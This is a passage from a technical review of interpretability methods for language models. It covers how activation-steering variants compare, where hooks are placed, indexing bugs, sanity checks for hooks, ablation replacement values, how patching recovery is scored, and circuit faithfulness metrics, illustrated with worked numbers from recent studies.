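| Matched addition | Final cosine | Changes |
| Spherical steering | Final cosine | Unchanged |
| Fixed rotation | Angle turned | Unchanged |

Matched addition calculates a separate coefficient for each token. For an activation of length r whose cosine with the steering direction is c, reaching a target cosine γ takes

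α = r [γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c].

For a perpendicular activation of length 100 and a target of 0.7, this gives a push of 98 and a final length of 140. Spherical steering reaches the same direction but keeps the length at 100, with components of 70 along the steering direction and 71 along the original activation.

The two methods performed about equally at low targets. At high targets, spherical steering raised perplexity on Wikipedia text much more than the other method did and lost more accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although the effects on the target concepts were similar on average. Aparin and Gaintseva then varied length more systematically by multiplying the output of spherical steering by a constant. The following table shows perplexity relative to the unsteered model and gains in the concept score in percentage points.

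| Target cosine | Perplexity, length × 0.9 | Perplexity, length kept | Perplexity, length × 1.2 | Gain, length kept | Gain, length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At a target of 0.7, the extra length nearly halves perplexity overall and lowers it in every split of the data. But the model is still badly broken, with perplexity 84 times its normal level, and it scores lower on the concept than at a target of 0.3, where length makes almost no difference. For comparison, the settings Raj chose within a 3-point loss budget raised perplexity by 6.6%, less than even the weakest steering in this table. Length matters most at strengths nobody would want to use. The target of 0.5 is the most interesting case, because the longer activations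 reduce perplexity by about a fifth and slightly improve the concept score.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that length acts as a kind of capacity, so that if steering takes up much of a fixed length, less remains for the token's other information. The normalisation formula makes this hard to accept as it stands. Matched addition and spherical steering produce vectors with the same direction, so the next attention block receives the same input from both, with the original content reduced by the same factor. The two methods start to differ only when that block adds its output to streams of different lengths. A simpler explanation may be that later blocks add harmful vectors because their inputs are heavily distorted, and that these vectors have less effect on a longer stream. The experiments do not test this explanation directly.

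Neither account easily explains why ordinary addition performed about the same with and without restoring the length, since these two versions also differ only in length. One possible reason is that a fixed vector barely turns very long activations, such as the one at the first token, whereas matched addition and spherical steering turn every activation all the way to the target. How the turning is distributed over tokens evidently matters a good deal, because fixed rotation caused much higher perplexity at large strengths than addition with length restored, although both preserve length and had the same average cosine.

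The cosine and the length do not fully describe an edit. Aparin and Gaintseva kept both fixed and rotated the part of the activation perpendicular to the steering direction by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which raised perplexity by a further 22–23%. The study used one layer per model and one way of building the direction, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

### Normalised vectors, restored lengths and rotations

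Papers can use "normalised" for different operations. Rescaling the steering vector to length one only makes the coefficient equal to the length of the added vector. The activation still gets longer, and how far it turns still depends on its original length. A unit vector with a coefficient of 100 turns a perpendicular activation of length 50 by 63 degrees and one of length 200 by 27 degrees. Restoring each activation's original length after the addition doesn't change these angles, whereas a 45-degree rotation turns both activations equally.

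The same angle of rotation can change an activation by very different amounts, depending on the plane. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates activations within a fixed plane constructed from the directions found at different layers, and leaves the part of the activation outside that plane unchanged. If an activation of length 100 has a component of length 20 in the plane, rotating that component by 180 degrees turns the whole activation by only 23 degrees. The same rotation in the plane that contains both the activation and the steering vector turns the activation by the full 180 degrees.

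For one of their main results, Vu and Nguyen tested a full circle of target angles in each kind of plane and measured the perplexity of the steered answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest perplexity was 2.7 with the fixed plane and 33.5 with the plane through the activation. They conclude that the fixed plane isolates the feature better. That may be true, but rotating in the fixed plane also leaves most of the activation unchanged, while at some angles rotating in the other plane replaces the whole activation with a vector along the steering direction. Both rotations preserve length, so length preservation cannot explain the difference.

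Vu and Nguyen's comparison between rotation and addition is better controlled, because they applied both at all layers and in the same plane, and tuned the strength of each. On measures of refusal in six models, the two methods had identical scores in 16 of 18 cases and differed by less than 2 percentage points in the other two. They also prove that adding a vector and then restoring the activation's original length rotates the activation by an angle that depends on the token. Rotation is still easier to tune because, unlike a coefficient, an angle has a fixed range.

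A comparison of Angular Steering with CAA as originally published would be much less informative. Angular Steering acts after every normalisation layer that feeds an attention or MLP block, or 56 places in a 28-layer model, while CAA usually changes the residual stream at one layer. A better score could come from the number of hooks, their position or the rotation.

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, attribute some of the failures of Angular Steering to changes in length, but its formula does not change the length. If h_P is the part of the activation in the plane and u is a unit vector in the plane at the target angle, the steered activation is

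h′ = h − h_P + ‖h_P‖u.

The formula replaces one part of the activation with another of the same length, and the rest is perpendicular to both, so the total length doesn't change. Dang and Ngo's proof shows only that the vector changes when the target angle is zero, as expected when rotating *to* an angle instead of *by* an angle. Their own method rotates by an angle and acts only at layers where the two sets of examples point in opposite directions along the steering direction. Its better results may well be real, but they can't be evidence that preserving length helps, because both methods preserve it.

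A similar problem arises when methods steer different tokens. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), the published version of Spherical Steering rotates an activation only if it points far enough towards the opposite of the target concept, whereas CAA moves every activation, including those that already express the concept. If Spherical Steering damages the text less, this may be because it leaves many tokens unsteered. Aparin and Gaintseva's version has no such condition, so the two versions of Spherical Steering are not interchangeable.

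*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) replaced the rotation in its safety-steering method with a matched additive update and found that rotation worked better on harmful prompts, while both mostly left harmless ones unchanged. The match may be imperfect, however, because updates of equal length can turn an activation by different angles. On an activation of length 100, a rotation along an arc of length 100 turns it by 57 degrees, while a straight perpendicular push of length 100 turns it by 45. The advantage could be attributed to length only if both versions reached the same angle at each token.

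## Where the hook is placed

A change to an activation affects only what the model computes from it afterwards. In a 28-layer model, a vector added after layer 10 still passes through 18 layers of attention and MLP blocks, while one added after the last layer passes through only the final normalisation and the matrix that produces the logits. The change can also affect only computations at the same token position or later ones, because attention carries information only forwards through the text.

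### Which layer

Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors that improved mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B at most layers, but the mechanism differed between layers. The last-layer vector alone closed over half of the gap between the base model and full training. It acted directly on the logits, mainly by making the answer start with "To". Appending "To" to the unsteered model's prompt raised accuracy by 10–11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. A researcher who looked only at the benchmark score might have wrongly concluded that the last layer contains a direction for mathematical reasoning.

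A vector added just before the last layer still passes through one attention block and one MLP block. To find out which mattered, the team added this vector at later points in the layer. Adding it after the attention block preserved over half of the gain. Letting it also affect the values of one attention head (the content that the head copies between tokens) recovered the rest. Neither intervention changes which tokens the head attends to, so this vector works mainly through the MLP block and the logits. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the vector after the attention block preserved about 70% of the gain, but no single head accounted for the rest.

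Sinii and colleagues tested whether a vector added at an early layer becomes the vector that training finds at later layers, by tracking the change it caused. One layer later, the change still pointed in much the same direction for every token, with cosines of at least 0.8 to the average change. Beyond that, it was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at the later layers. Similar scores at layers 10 and 20 are therefore poor evidence that both interventions use the same mechanism. The study used trained vectors, and averaged vectors such as CAA's may behave differently.

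### Which point within the layer

If x is the residual stream entering a layer, the usual design computes

y = x + Attention(Norm(x)),

z = y + MLP(Norm(y)),

and passes z to the next layer. A fixed vector reaches different parts of this computation depending on where the hook adds it:

| Vector added to | This layer's attention block | This layer's MLP block | Residual stream itself |
|---|---|---|---|
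| Layer input, x | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normalised input of the attention block | Yes | Only through the attention output | No |
| Attention output | No | Yes | Yes |
| Normalised input of the MLP block | No | Yes | No |
| MLP output or layer output | No | No | Yes |

The MLP output and the layer output share a row because y + (MLP(Norm(y)) + v) is the same as z + v. For a fixed vector, the two hooks are interchangeable. (In Gemma 2, this holds only if the hook acts after the extra normalisation of the MLP output.)

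*Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) compared four of these points in three models: the residual stream, the attention block, the normalisation before the MLP block, and the MLP block. Steering worked at all four, but was strongest and most stable in the residual stream. However, Cui and Chen built each vector at the point where they injected it, so the vector changed along with the hook. A mean difference in the MLP output contains only what that block writes, whereas one in the residual stream includes contributions from all earlier layers. If their residual-stream hook acts on the layer output, its advantage over the MLP hook can only come from the vector and its strength. Building a vector at one point and injecting it at another would separate the effect of the vector from that of the hook's position, but Cui and Chen dropped this idea after unpromising early results.

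The two hooks stop being interchangeable when the edit depends on the activation. Multiplying the MLP output by 1.1 adds a tenth of what the MLP block wrote, while multiplying the layer output by 1.1 adds a tenth of everything in the residual stream. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, analysed trained edits of this kind. They proved that the best linear edit to the layer output can imitate a linear edit to the MLP output with a relative squared error of

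Σ wᵢ sin²θᵢ,

where the weights wᵢ add up to one and the angles θᵢ measure how differently the two points arrange the same set of inputs. The error is small if the MLP block keeps similar inputs similar. They recommend editing the layer output, partly because the MLP output was only 40–70% as long as the layer output in a small Llama model. The length is a weak argument, since a short contribution can still carry the information that matters, but the layer output does give the edit access to the attention output and everything from earlier layers.

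Hook placement matters even more for patching. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied robot-control models, most of them built on language models. X-VLA failed every task when the output of any single layer was set to zero. In a similar test on SmolVLA, average success on one group of tasks fell only from 74.8% to 71.0%. This gap may reflect where the hooks were placed rather than a difference in robustness. SmolVLA's code bypasses the function that normally runs a whole layer, so the researchers had to zero the MLP output instead. That removes one contribution to the residual stream, whereas zeroing a layer's output erases the entire stream.

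The same difference affects their main comparison. Activations injected from another task took control of the robot 99.6% of the time in the model π0.5, but only 52.1% in SmolVLA. Grant and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to SmolVLA's architecture, but the weaker intervention could also explain it. They acknowledge in their appendix that the SmolVLA hook leaves the rest of the residual stream intact.

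Hooks inside the attention block can cause a more specific kind of damage. For each token, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens. The better the match, the more attention the head pays to that token. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, added a steering vector r, multiplied by λ, to the queries. This changes the score for token j by

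λ (r · kⱼ) / √d′,

where kⱼ is the token's key and d′ is the number of entries in it. If the change were the same for every token, it would cancel out in the softmax. Usually it isn't. Suppose a relevant token has a score of 3 and twenty others have a score of 0. The relevant token receives 50% of the attention. If steering lowers its score to 2, it receives 27%.

In the models Luo and colleagues tested, fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens in the context typically received 80% of the attention. Steering often moved attention away from these tokens, and more so at higher strengths. When the researchers removed only the parts of the vector that caused this shift, they kept over 95% of the steering effect and reduced the performance loss on other tasks by a factor of five to seven. This is good evidence that misplaced attention causes much of the damage in query steering. Steering the residual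 stream changes the queries, keys, values and MLP input all at once, so it probably does similar damage, but the cause is harder to isolate.

### Which tokens, and when

A model processes the whole prompt in one pass and stores the keys and values of every token. It then runs one pass for each new token, reusing the stored keys and values. A hook that acts only on the prompt can therefore influence the entire answer by changing the keys and values stored in later layers. Applying the hook only during generation leaves the prompt's keys and values unchanged.

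The boundary between the prompt pass and generation is easy to misplace. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last token of the prompt, so a hook that skips the prompt pass cannot affect that word. Skipping it would remove much of the gain from Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector, which mostly promoted "To" as the opening word.

Steering only the generated tokens can also shift attention between the prompt and the answer. If steering adds the same vector b to every key, all the attention scores for a query q change by q · b (divided by √d′ as before), and the softmax cancels the change. If steering adds b only to the keys of generated tokens, their scores all rise or fall relative to those of the prompt. Normalisation and position encoding complicate this calculation, but the shift in attention may partly explain cases where a steered model ignores its instructions.

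Published experiments apply the hook in very different places. CAA steers every token after the user's prompt. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), a plug-in for the text-generation software vLLM, steers chosen layers during generation. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) patches a single token in one late layer during the prompt pass, in models that read both images and text. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steers only at paragraph breaks in a model's written reasoning, to stop it from rechecking its work. At a relative strength of 1, this shortened the generated text by 45.8% on a test of school mathematics, while accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. This result is weak evidence of what strength the same model would tolerate at every token.

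Adding a steering vector at more positions does not always improve results much. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) trained vectors that made the smallest GPT-2 model reproduce a given sentence. Adding the vector at every step worked negligibly better than adding it at the first step. However, reproducing a fixed sentence is an unusual task because each correct word helps the model predict the next.

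### Where the vector comes from

Where an experimenter reads activations to build a vector matters as much as where they inject it. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the vector while keeping the injection method fixed. They steered three models towards topics, styles, refusal and nonsense, and counted an answer as a success only if it showed the target and remained readable. The table gives the average success rates.

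| Text used to build the vector | Activation at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Vectors built from answers that already showed the behaviour did worst. The best source was the last token of the prompt, after the model had processed the instruction but before it began to answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering works best with a representation of what the model is about to do. For each source, they kept the best result across many layers and steering strengths, so the success rates are probably too high, but the differences between sources are large. A weak steering result may therefore reflect a poor source rather than the lack of a usable direction.

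Experimenters sometimes accidentally read the wrong token. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) built vectors to represent whether a model recognises it is being tested. Reading activations at a fixed position often captured padding (filler tokens that make the texts in a batch equal in length) or the token that ends the text. The researchers switched to reading the closing bracket after the chosen answer, which they located separately for each type of model.

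*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports clear internal differences between right and wrong answers in six models, but none in Qwen2 1.5B. That model's tokeniser split several of the answers into pieces, so the code read a position outside the answer. The paper now warns against treating the Qwen2 result as evidence that a model must reach a minimum size to show these differences.

Comparing token IDs is an easy safeguard. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the model the same answer text under two descriptions of who wrote it, and checks that the answer's tokens are identical in every pair before subtracting the activations.

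### Software errors that look like findings

Confusing a layer's input with its output shifts an experiment by one layer, because each layer's output is the next layer's input. This mistake is easy to make in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Its lists of saved activations and layers are both numbered from zero, but the activations begin with the embeddings. Entry 13 is therefore the output of the thirteenth layer, while layer 13 is the fourteenth. A vector read from entry 13 and added to the output of layer 13 goes in one layer too late. Published examples of this mistake are hard to find, perhaps because steering at neighbouring layers often gives similar results. It would matter more in a study that claims to identify the layer where a piece of information first appears.

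The best-documented indexing error comes from *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, which patched the residual stream from a run with the correct answer into a run with the wrong one, a layer at a time. Recovery was about zero throughout Llama 2 13B and small in Mistral 7B, but around one or higher at every layer of StableLM-2 1.6B, even the earliest. According to the paper, the saved activations in StableLM-2 were numbered differently from the hooked layers, so every patch inserted a state from near the end of the computation.

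The paper excludes the StableLM result but has not yet repeated the experiment with corrected code. It also argues that recovery can never legitimately exceed one, but a patch can overshoot. The flat profile is better evidence of a bug, although some correct experiments also produce one. If a hook replaces the residual stream at every token position, the rest of the run repeats the clean one, so recovery is one at every layer.

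Another error can occur in software that splits the residual stream in two. Vitenko notes that vLLM stores it as two arrays, whose sum is the activation that the next layer uses. Adding a fixed vector to one array is harmless, because the sum changes by the same vector, but adding it to both doubles the intended change. If a saved activation replaces only one array, the other is still added to it. Rotating only one array, or setting the steering strength from its length, also gives the wrong result. Vitenko's hook edits the sum as a precaution, though no published result seems to have been traced to this mistake.

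A hook may also have no effect at all. In one of Grant and colleagues' models, injecting activations from a different task left the output identical, bit for bit. The researchers concluded that this hook could provide no evidence about the model, though a careless reader could mistake the result for robustness.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) lists further errors found during a study of AI agents. A faulty conversion of the OLMo-3 model had left an attention weight unfilled, so different prompts produced identical activations at the last token. The team noticed because its code checked for identical activations. The team also used a library that rewrites a model's weights before an experiment, which changes the values in the residual stream, and passed these changed values to a sparse autoencoder trained on the original ones. A reconstruction error of 8.65 prompted an investigation,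 but the team found the mistake only by reading the code. The error was still 8.58 after the correction, because the measure itself was unsuitable. A vector built in one library and injected in another could go wrong in the same way.

Researchers could also plausibly steer padding by accident, though the published cases involve only reading activations from it. If a batch is padded on the right, a hook that edits the last position would steer only the longest prompts, because in the others it would edit padding, which has no effect on the output. The effect of steering would then appear to depend on prompt length.

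### Checks on the hook

The basic test is to run a hook that changes nothing. The experimenter adds a vector of zeros, or replaces an activation with itself, and checks that the logits match those of a run without the hook, up to rounding. This catches hooks that corrupt the output. For example, the hooks in an early version of *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* conflicted with the library's own hooks and sometimes produced invalid numbers without raising an error.

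Grant and colleagues ran this test and found a cosine similarity of 1.0 between the outputs with and without the hook. They took this as confirmation that the hook was reaching the model, but a hook that never runs would give the same result. The test therefore needs a second check, in which the hook makes a change so large that the output must differ.

Several other checks cover what these two miss:

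- Save an activation and patch it back into the same run at the same place. The output should not change. Adding zeros would not have exposed the StableLM error, but this test would, because a state from near the end of the model does not belong in its first layer.
- Log the token, the activation before and after the edit, and the input to the next layer. The difference should be αv at the intended tokens and zero elsewhere, and the logits at earlier positions should stay the same. Vitenko's audits confirmed in a similar way that the vector went in only at the intended tokens.
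- Count how often the hook runs. For an answer of 100 tokens, the usual procedure takes 100 passes, one for the prompt and one for each of the first 99 tokens of the answer.
- Add the same fixed vector to the MLP output, the layer output and the next layer's input. In the usual design, all three must give the same result, so any difference points to a misplaced hook.
- Run a short prompt alone and then in a batch with longer ones. If the steering effect changes by more than rounding error, the hook is probably counting padding.
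- Repeat the experiment at neighbouring layers. A sudden jump calls for an explanation, but it need not be a bug: the weak results of Sinii and colleagues at layers 23 and 24 came from the model's own normalisation. A smooth curve doesn't prove that the numbering is right either, because shifting every hook by one layer leaves the curve just as smooth.

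## What replaces a patched activation, and how recovery is scored

After placing a hook correctly, the experimenter has to choose the value it inserts. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit of the correct answer on one prompt, 4 on average over a dataset, and 1 on a corrupted prompt. Suppose also that later components don't respond to changes in the head's output. Replacing that output with zeros lowers the logit by 5, replacing it with the average lowers it by 1, and replacing it with the output from the corrupted prompt lowers it by 4. All three figures are correct, but how important the head appears depends heavily on the choice of replacement.

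### Five replacement values

Ablation disables a component by overwriting its output. The simplest version, zero ablation, overwrites it with zeros to test what the model does when the component writes nothing. But later layers were trained to work with the component's usual output, including any part that is the same for every prompt. Removing that constant part can cause damage that has little to do with the task.

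The choice of replacement can change whether a connection looks important. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports the proportion of x's among the characters so far. The model uses one of its connections only for token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with zeros erases the positions, so the connection looks essential. Inserting the value from another prompt keeps the same positions and changes nothing, so the connection looks irrelevant. Whether it belongs to the mechanism depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

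Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a dataset. This keeps what is constant across the dataset and removes what varies, so it tests how much the component's response to the specific input matters. The result depends on the dataset. An average over sentences whose next word should be a name will still help the model produce a name, while an average over general web text probably won't. The average may also be a vector that no real prompt produces.

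Using a value from another prompt avoids that last problem, at least for the patched component taken alone. If the other prompt is chosen to match the original, the differences between the two determine what the patch can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates where the model represents the language, while patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates where it processes the landmark. Resample ablation instead takes the value from a randomly chosen prompt, so the difference it tests changes with each draw.

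With both, the inserted value may carry information of its own. A head that normally signals that John is the repeated name may now signal Alice, and the model may go wrong because of the false signal rather than the loss of the true one. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing, as opposed to deletion.

The experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the input rather than to the component under test. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They added noise to the embeddings of the prompt's subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restored clean activations one place at a time to see which brought back the answer "Paris". The method needs no second prompt, but the amount of noise matters a good deal. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still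 give the right answer.

Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a\* = argmin over a of E[L(M_a(x), M(x))].

Here M(x) is the model's normal prediction on prompt x, M_a(x) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, L measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over prompts. The minimum over a measures how well the rest of the model could do with no information about the prompt from this component. Zeros and means are also constants, so they cannot do less damage than the best constant. A randomly resampled value cannot either, because its expected damage is an average over possible values, which is never below the minimum.

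Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. They attribute the other methods' extra damage to spoofing. The rank correlation of component rankings with those from matched-prompt patching also differed, at 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

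Optimal ablation can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a component look less important than it is. The constant contains no information about the individual prompt, but training can add information about the task. If every prompt in a dataset had the same answer, a constant could supply that answer, and the component that normally computes it would look unnecessary. In the name task the answers vary, but a constant could still make names in general more likely.

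### Noise or swapped tokens

Much of the current advice on patching comes from Zhang and Nanda, who repeated several published experiments with different ways of corrupting the input and scoring recovery. For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They patched the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject, five adjacent layers at a time.

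With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which fitted Meng and colleagues' hypothesis that MLP blocks in the early to middle layers recall the fact. The peak hardly stood out when subjects were swapped instead, and across window sizes it was two to five times as high with noise. But on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did.

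On the name task in GPT-2 small, they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name and patched each attention head in turn. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Wang and colleagues had already identified three name movers, heads that copy the correct name to the output, and four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When they scored recovery by probability, swapping names detected one name mover and three of the other four heads, while adding noise detected no name movers and two of the other four. Noise also made head 10 in layer 0 look harmful, though earlier evidence suggests that this head helps by detecting the repetition.

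Patching with either corruption failed to identify most of the name movers. When Zhang and Nanda instead changed the first mentions of the two names and kept the later one, most combinations of corruption and score detected all three name movers but none of the heads that steer them. The choice of tokens to corrupt therefore mattered at least as much as the kind of corruption.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanism as well as removing information. On normal prompts, the name mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Under noise, they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. That alone is weak evidence, since losing the information about which name is repeated should also split attention roughly evenly. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers was a better test. It brought back the whole logit difference after a swap (a recovery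 of 1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49), so noise had evidently disturbed something else too.

They ran a further test on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 45. Scored by logit difference, the two corruptions detected these helpful heads, written as layer and head:

| Corruption | Helpful heads detected |
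|---|---|
| Last two digits of the year changed to 01 | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 |
| Noise | 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1, 10.4 |

Zhang and Nanda describe the two methods' results as mostly disjoint. That seems too strong here, because three of the five heads appear in both rows. The two heads missing from the noise row, 6.9 and 8.11, had also appeared in earlier studies of the task. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens whenever a suitable counterpart exists, and using noise only when none does.

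### When the denominator is small

The recovery score divides the movement that a patch causes by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. This makes results comparable between tasks, but it also inflates small effects where the gap is narrow. In this invented example, the patch raises the logit difference by 0.1 on both prompts:

| Prompt | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
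| A | 3.50 | −3.50 | −3.40 | 0.014 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.000 |

The model barely distinguishes the clean and corrupted versions of prompt B, so a trivial change counts as full recovery. Averaging the two prompts' recoveries gives 0.51, which would make the component look important, whereas dividing the average change from patching by the average gap between clean and corrupted scores gives 0.028. If B's clean score were 0.04 instead of 0.15, the same patch would give a recovery of −10.

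When Miller and colleagues calculated a similar ratio for each prompt separately, some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Zhang and Nanda traced an extremely sharp peak in the arithmetic experiment to a score that divided by the probability of the correct answer in the corrupted run. Swapping the numbers had made that probability tiny.

Researchers have dealt with small denominators in several ways. The score in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* divides the average gain by the average reference gain, and the denominator stayed positive in every resample of the prompts. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) removes pairs with small denominators before scoring, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one task. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) counts how often the patched model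 ranks the correct option above the wrong one, which avoids the division.

The ratio of averages is probably the best default because it keeps every prompt and still gives credit for partial effects, although it gives more weight to prompts with wide gaps. Filtering changes which prompts the result describes, so the researcher should fix the cut-off before looking at any patched runs. Counting correct rankings gives no credit to a patch that moves the model most of the way to the right answer.

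### Probability or logit difference

Suppose the correct name has a probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, and patching one head lowers its logit by 2 without changing any other logit. The logit difference falls by 2, a large effect when the clean and corrupted runs' logit differences are 7 apart. The probability falls only from 0.03 to 0.004. If the correct name had started with a probability of 0.50, the same patch would have lowered it to 0.12.

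Zhang and Nanda detected head 10 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small, which lowers the score of the correct name, by logit difference but not by probability. The corrupted run gave the correct name an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The threshold for detection was a fall of 0.027, and this head caused a fall of 0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability dropped to 0.0005. They could then detect neither of the two heads known to lower the correct name's score by probability, but still detected both by logit difference.

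The choice of score also affected where factual recall seemed to happen. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect of patching MLP outputs at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens. With noise, this ratio was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the last token had the larger effect under the first score and the middle tokens had the larger effect under the second. With swapped subjects, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22.

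Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, but it has a serious weakness. It can rise because the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the correct answer's logit doesn't rise. Suppose the clean run scores 3.5 and the corrupted run −3.5. A patch that breaks the model and leaves both names equally unlikely gives a logit difference of 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.5 even though the model has recovered nothing.

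A patch can increase the logit difference by weakening the wrong answer without restoring the right one. In that case, only the wrong answer's log probability changes, so reporting the two answers separately reveals the problem. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patched all 36 layers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 160 prompt pairs and reported each answer's log probability alongside the logit difference.

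*Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports the difference between the two answers' probabilities, because it always lies between −1 and 1 and is easier to compare across prompts. This is a useful second score, particularly for tasks with many correct answers, where the probabilities of all valid completions can be added up. But its bounds also cause the floor effect, so it is a poor replacement for the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several scores, since this takes little computation compared with running the model. They advise against relying on accuracy when searching for components, because a component can contribute a lot without changing the model's answer to the correct one.

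### One layer or a window

Meng and colleagues often restored several adjacent layers at once because single layers had little effect. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of this joint patching with the sum of the single-layer effects. In GPT-2 XL, using noise to corrupt the prompt and probability to score recovery, as in the original study, they found that the peak effect for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed single-layer effects. The single-layer results had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

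Zhang and Nanda suggest that a window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between the patched layers, or that the layers may together carry out a step that none could complete alone. Either would be a real property of the model, but it would belong to the whole window rather than to the layer at its centre. Overlapping windows also make an effect harder to locate. If layer 16 alone were responsible for an effect, every five-layer window centred on layers 14 to 18 would show it. They advise patching single layers first, and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

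Those small effects may partly come from the noise. Li and Janson repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL with a trained constant in place of the noisy subject embeddings. The best window of five attention layers, 30 to 34, recovered 42.6% of the lost probability when patched at the last token, compared with a peak of 20.2% under noise. Layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered over 8% on their own. The peak is higher partly because they trained the constants to maximise recovery. That training cannot explain why windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered less than under noise, averaging 1.7% instead of 7.0%.

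### How faithful is a circuit?

After finding a circuit, researchers usually test whether it is enough to perform the task by ablating everything outside it. Faithfulness is the share of the model's original performance that remains. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small. They replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its mean over sentences containing three different names, and did the same for the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit did not use them.

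Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways. Resampled values gave lower scores than means, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions originally chosen. Ablating individual connections between components gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. In the version that best matched Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. The number of sentences used to calculate the mean and the order of the names in the prompt also affected the score.

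The scores also varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning as much as 50 percentage points. An average near 100% can therefore come from a circuit that scores far above 100% on some prompts and fails on others. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. If activations are replaced with zeros, the circuit must include the components that determine that a name should come next. If they are replaced with means over sentences about people, the circuit doesn't need those components because the means already carry that information. No two of the seven earlier circuit studies they reviewed had made all the same choices.

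Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, responded by fixing the test. Each prompt has a set of assigned counterfactual prompts, and activations from a counterfactual replace everything outside the circuit. Their formula also subtracts the score of an empty circuit:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty),

where each term is a logit difference. With invented figures, a circuit that scores 3.0 when the full model scores 3.5 is 86% faithful by the simple ratio. If the empty circuit scores −3.0, because the inserted activations favour the other answer, the same circuit is 92% faithful by this formula.

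Mueller and colleagues calculate faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and summarise the results with two scores. The first is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which is higher when circuits include components that help performance. The second is the area between that curve and 1, which grows when a circuit does either worse or better than the full model. The table gives the second score, where lower is better, for circuits found using three different replacement values. All the circuits were found by edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection.

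| Task and model | Mean | Optimal constant | Counterfactual prompt | Random circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Indirect objects, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

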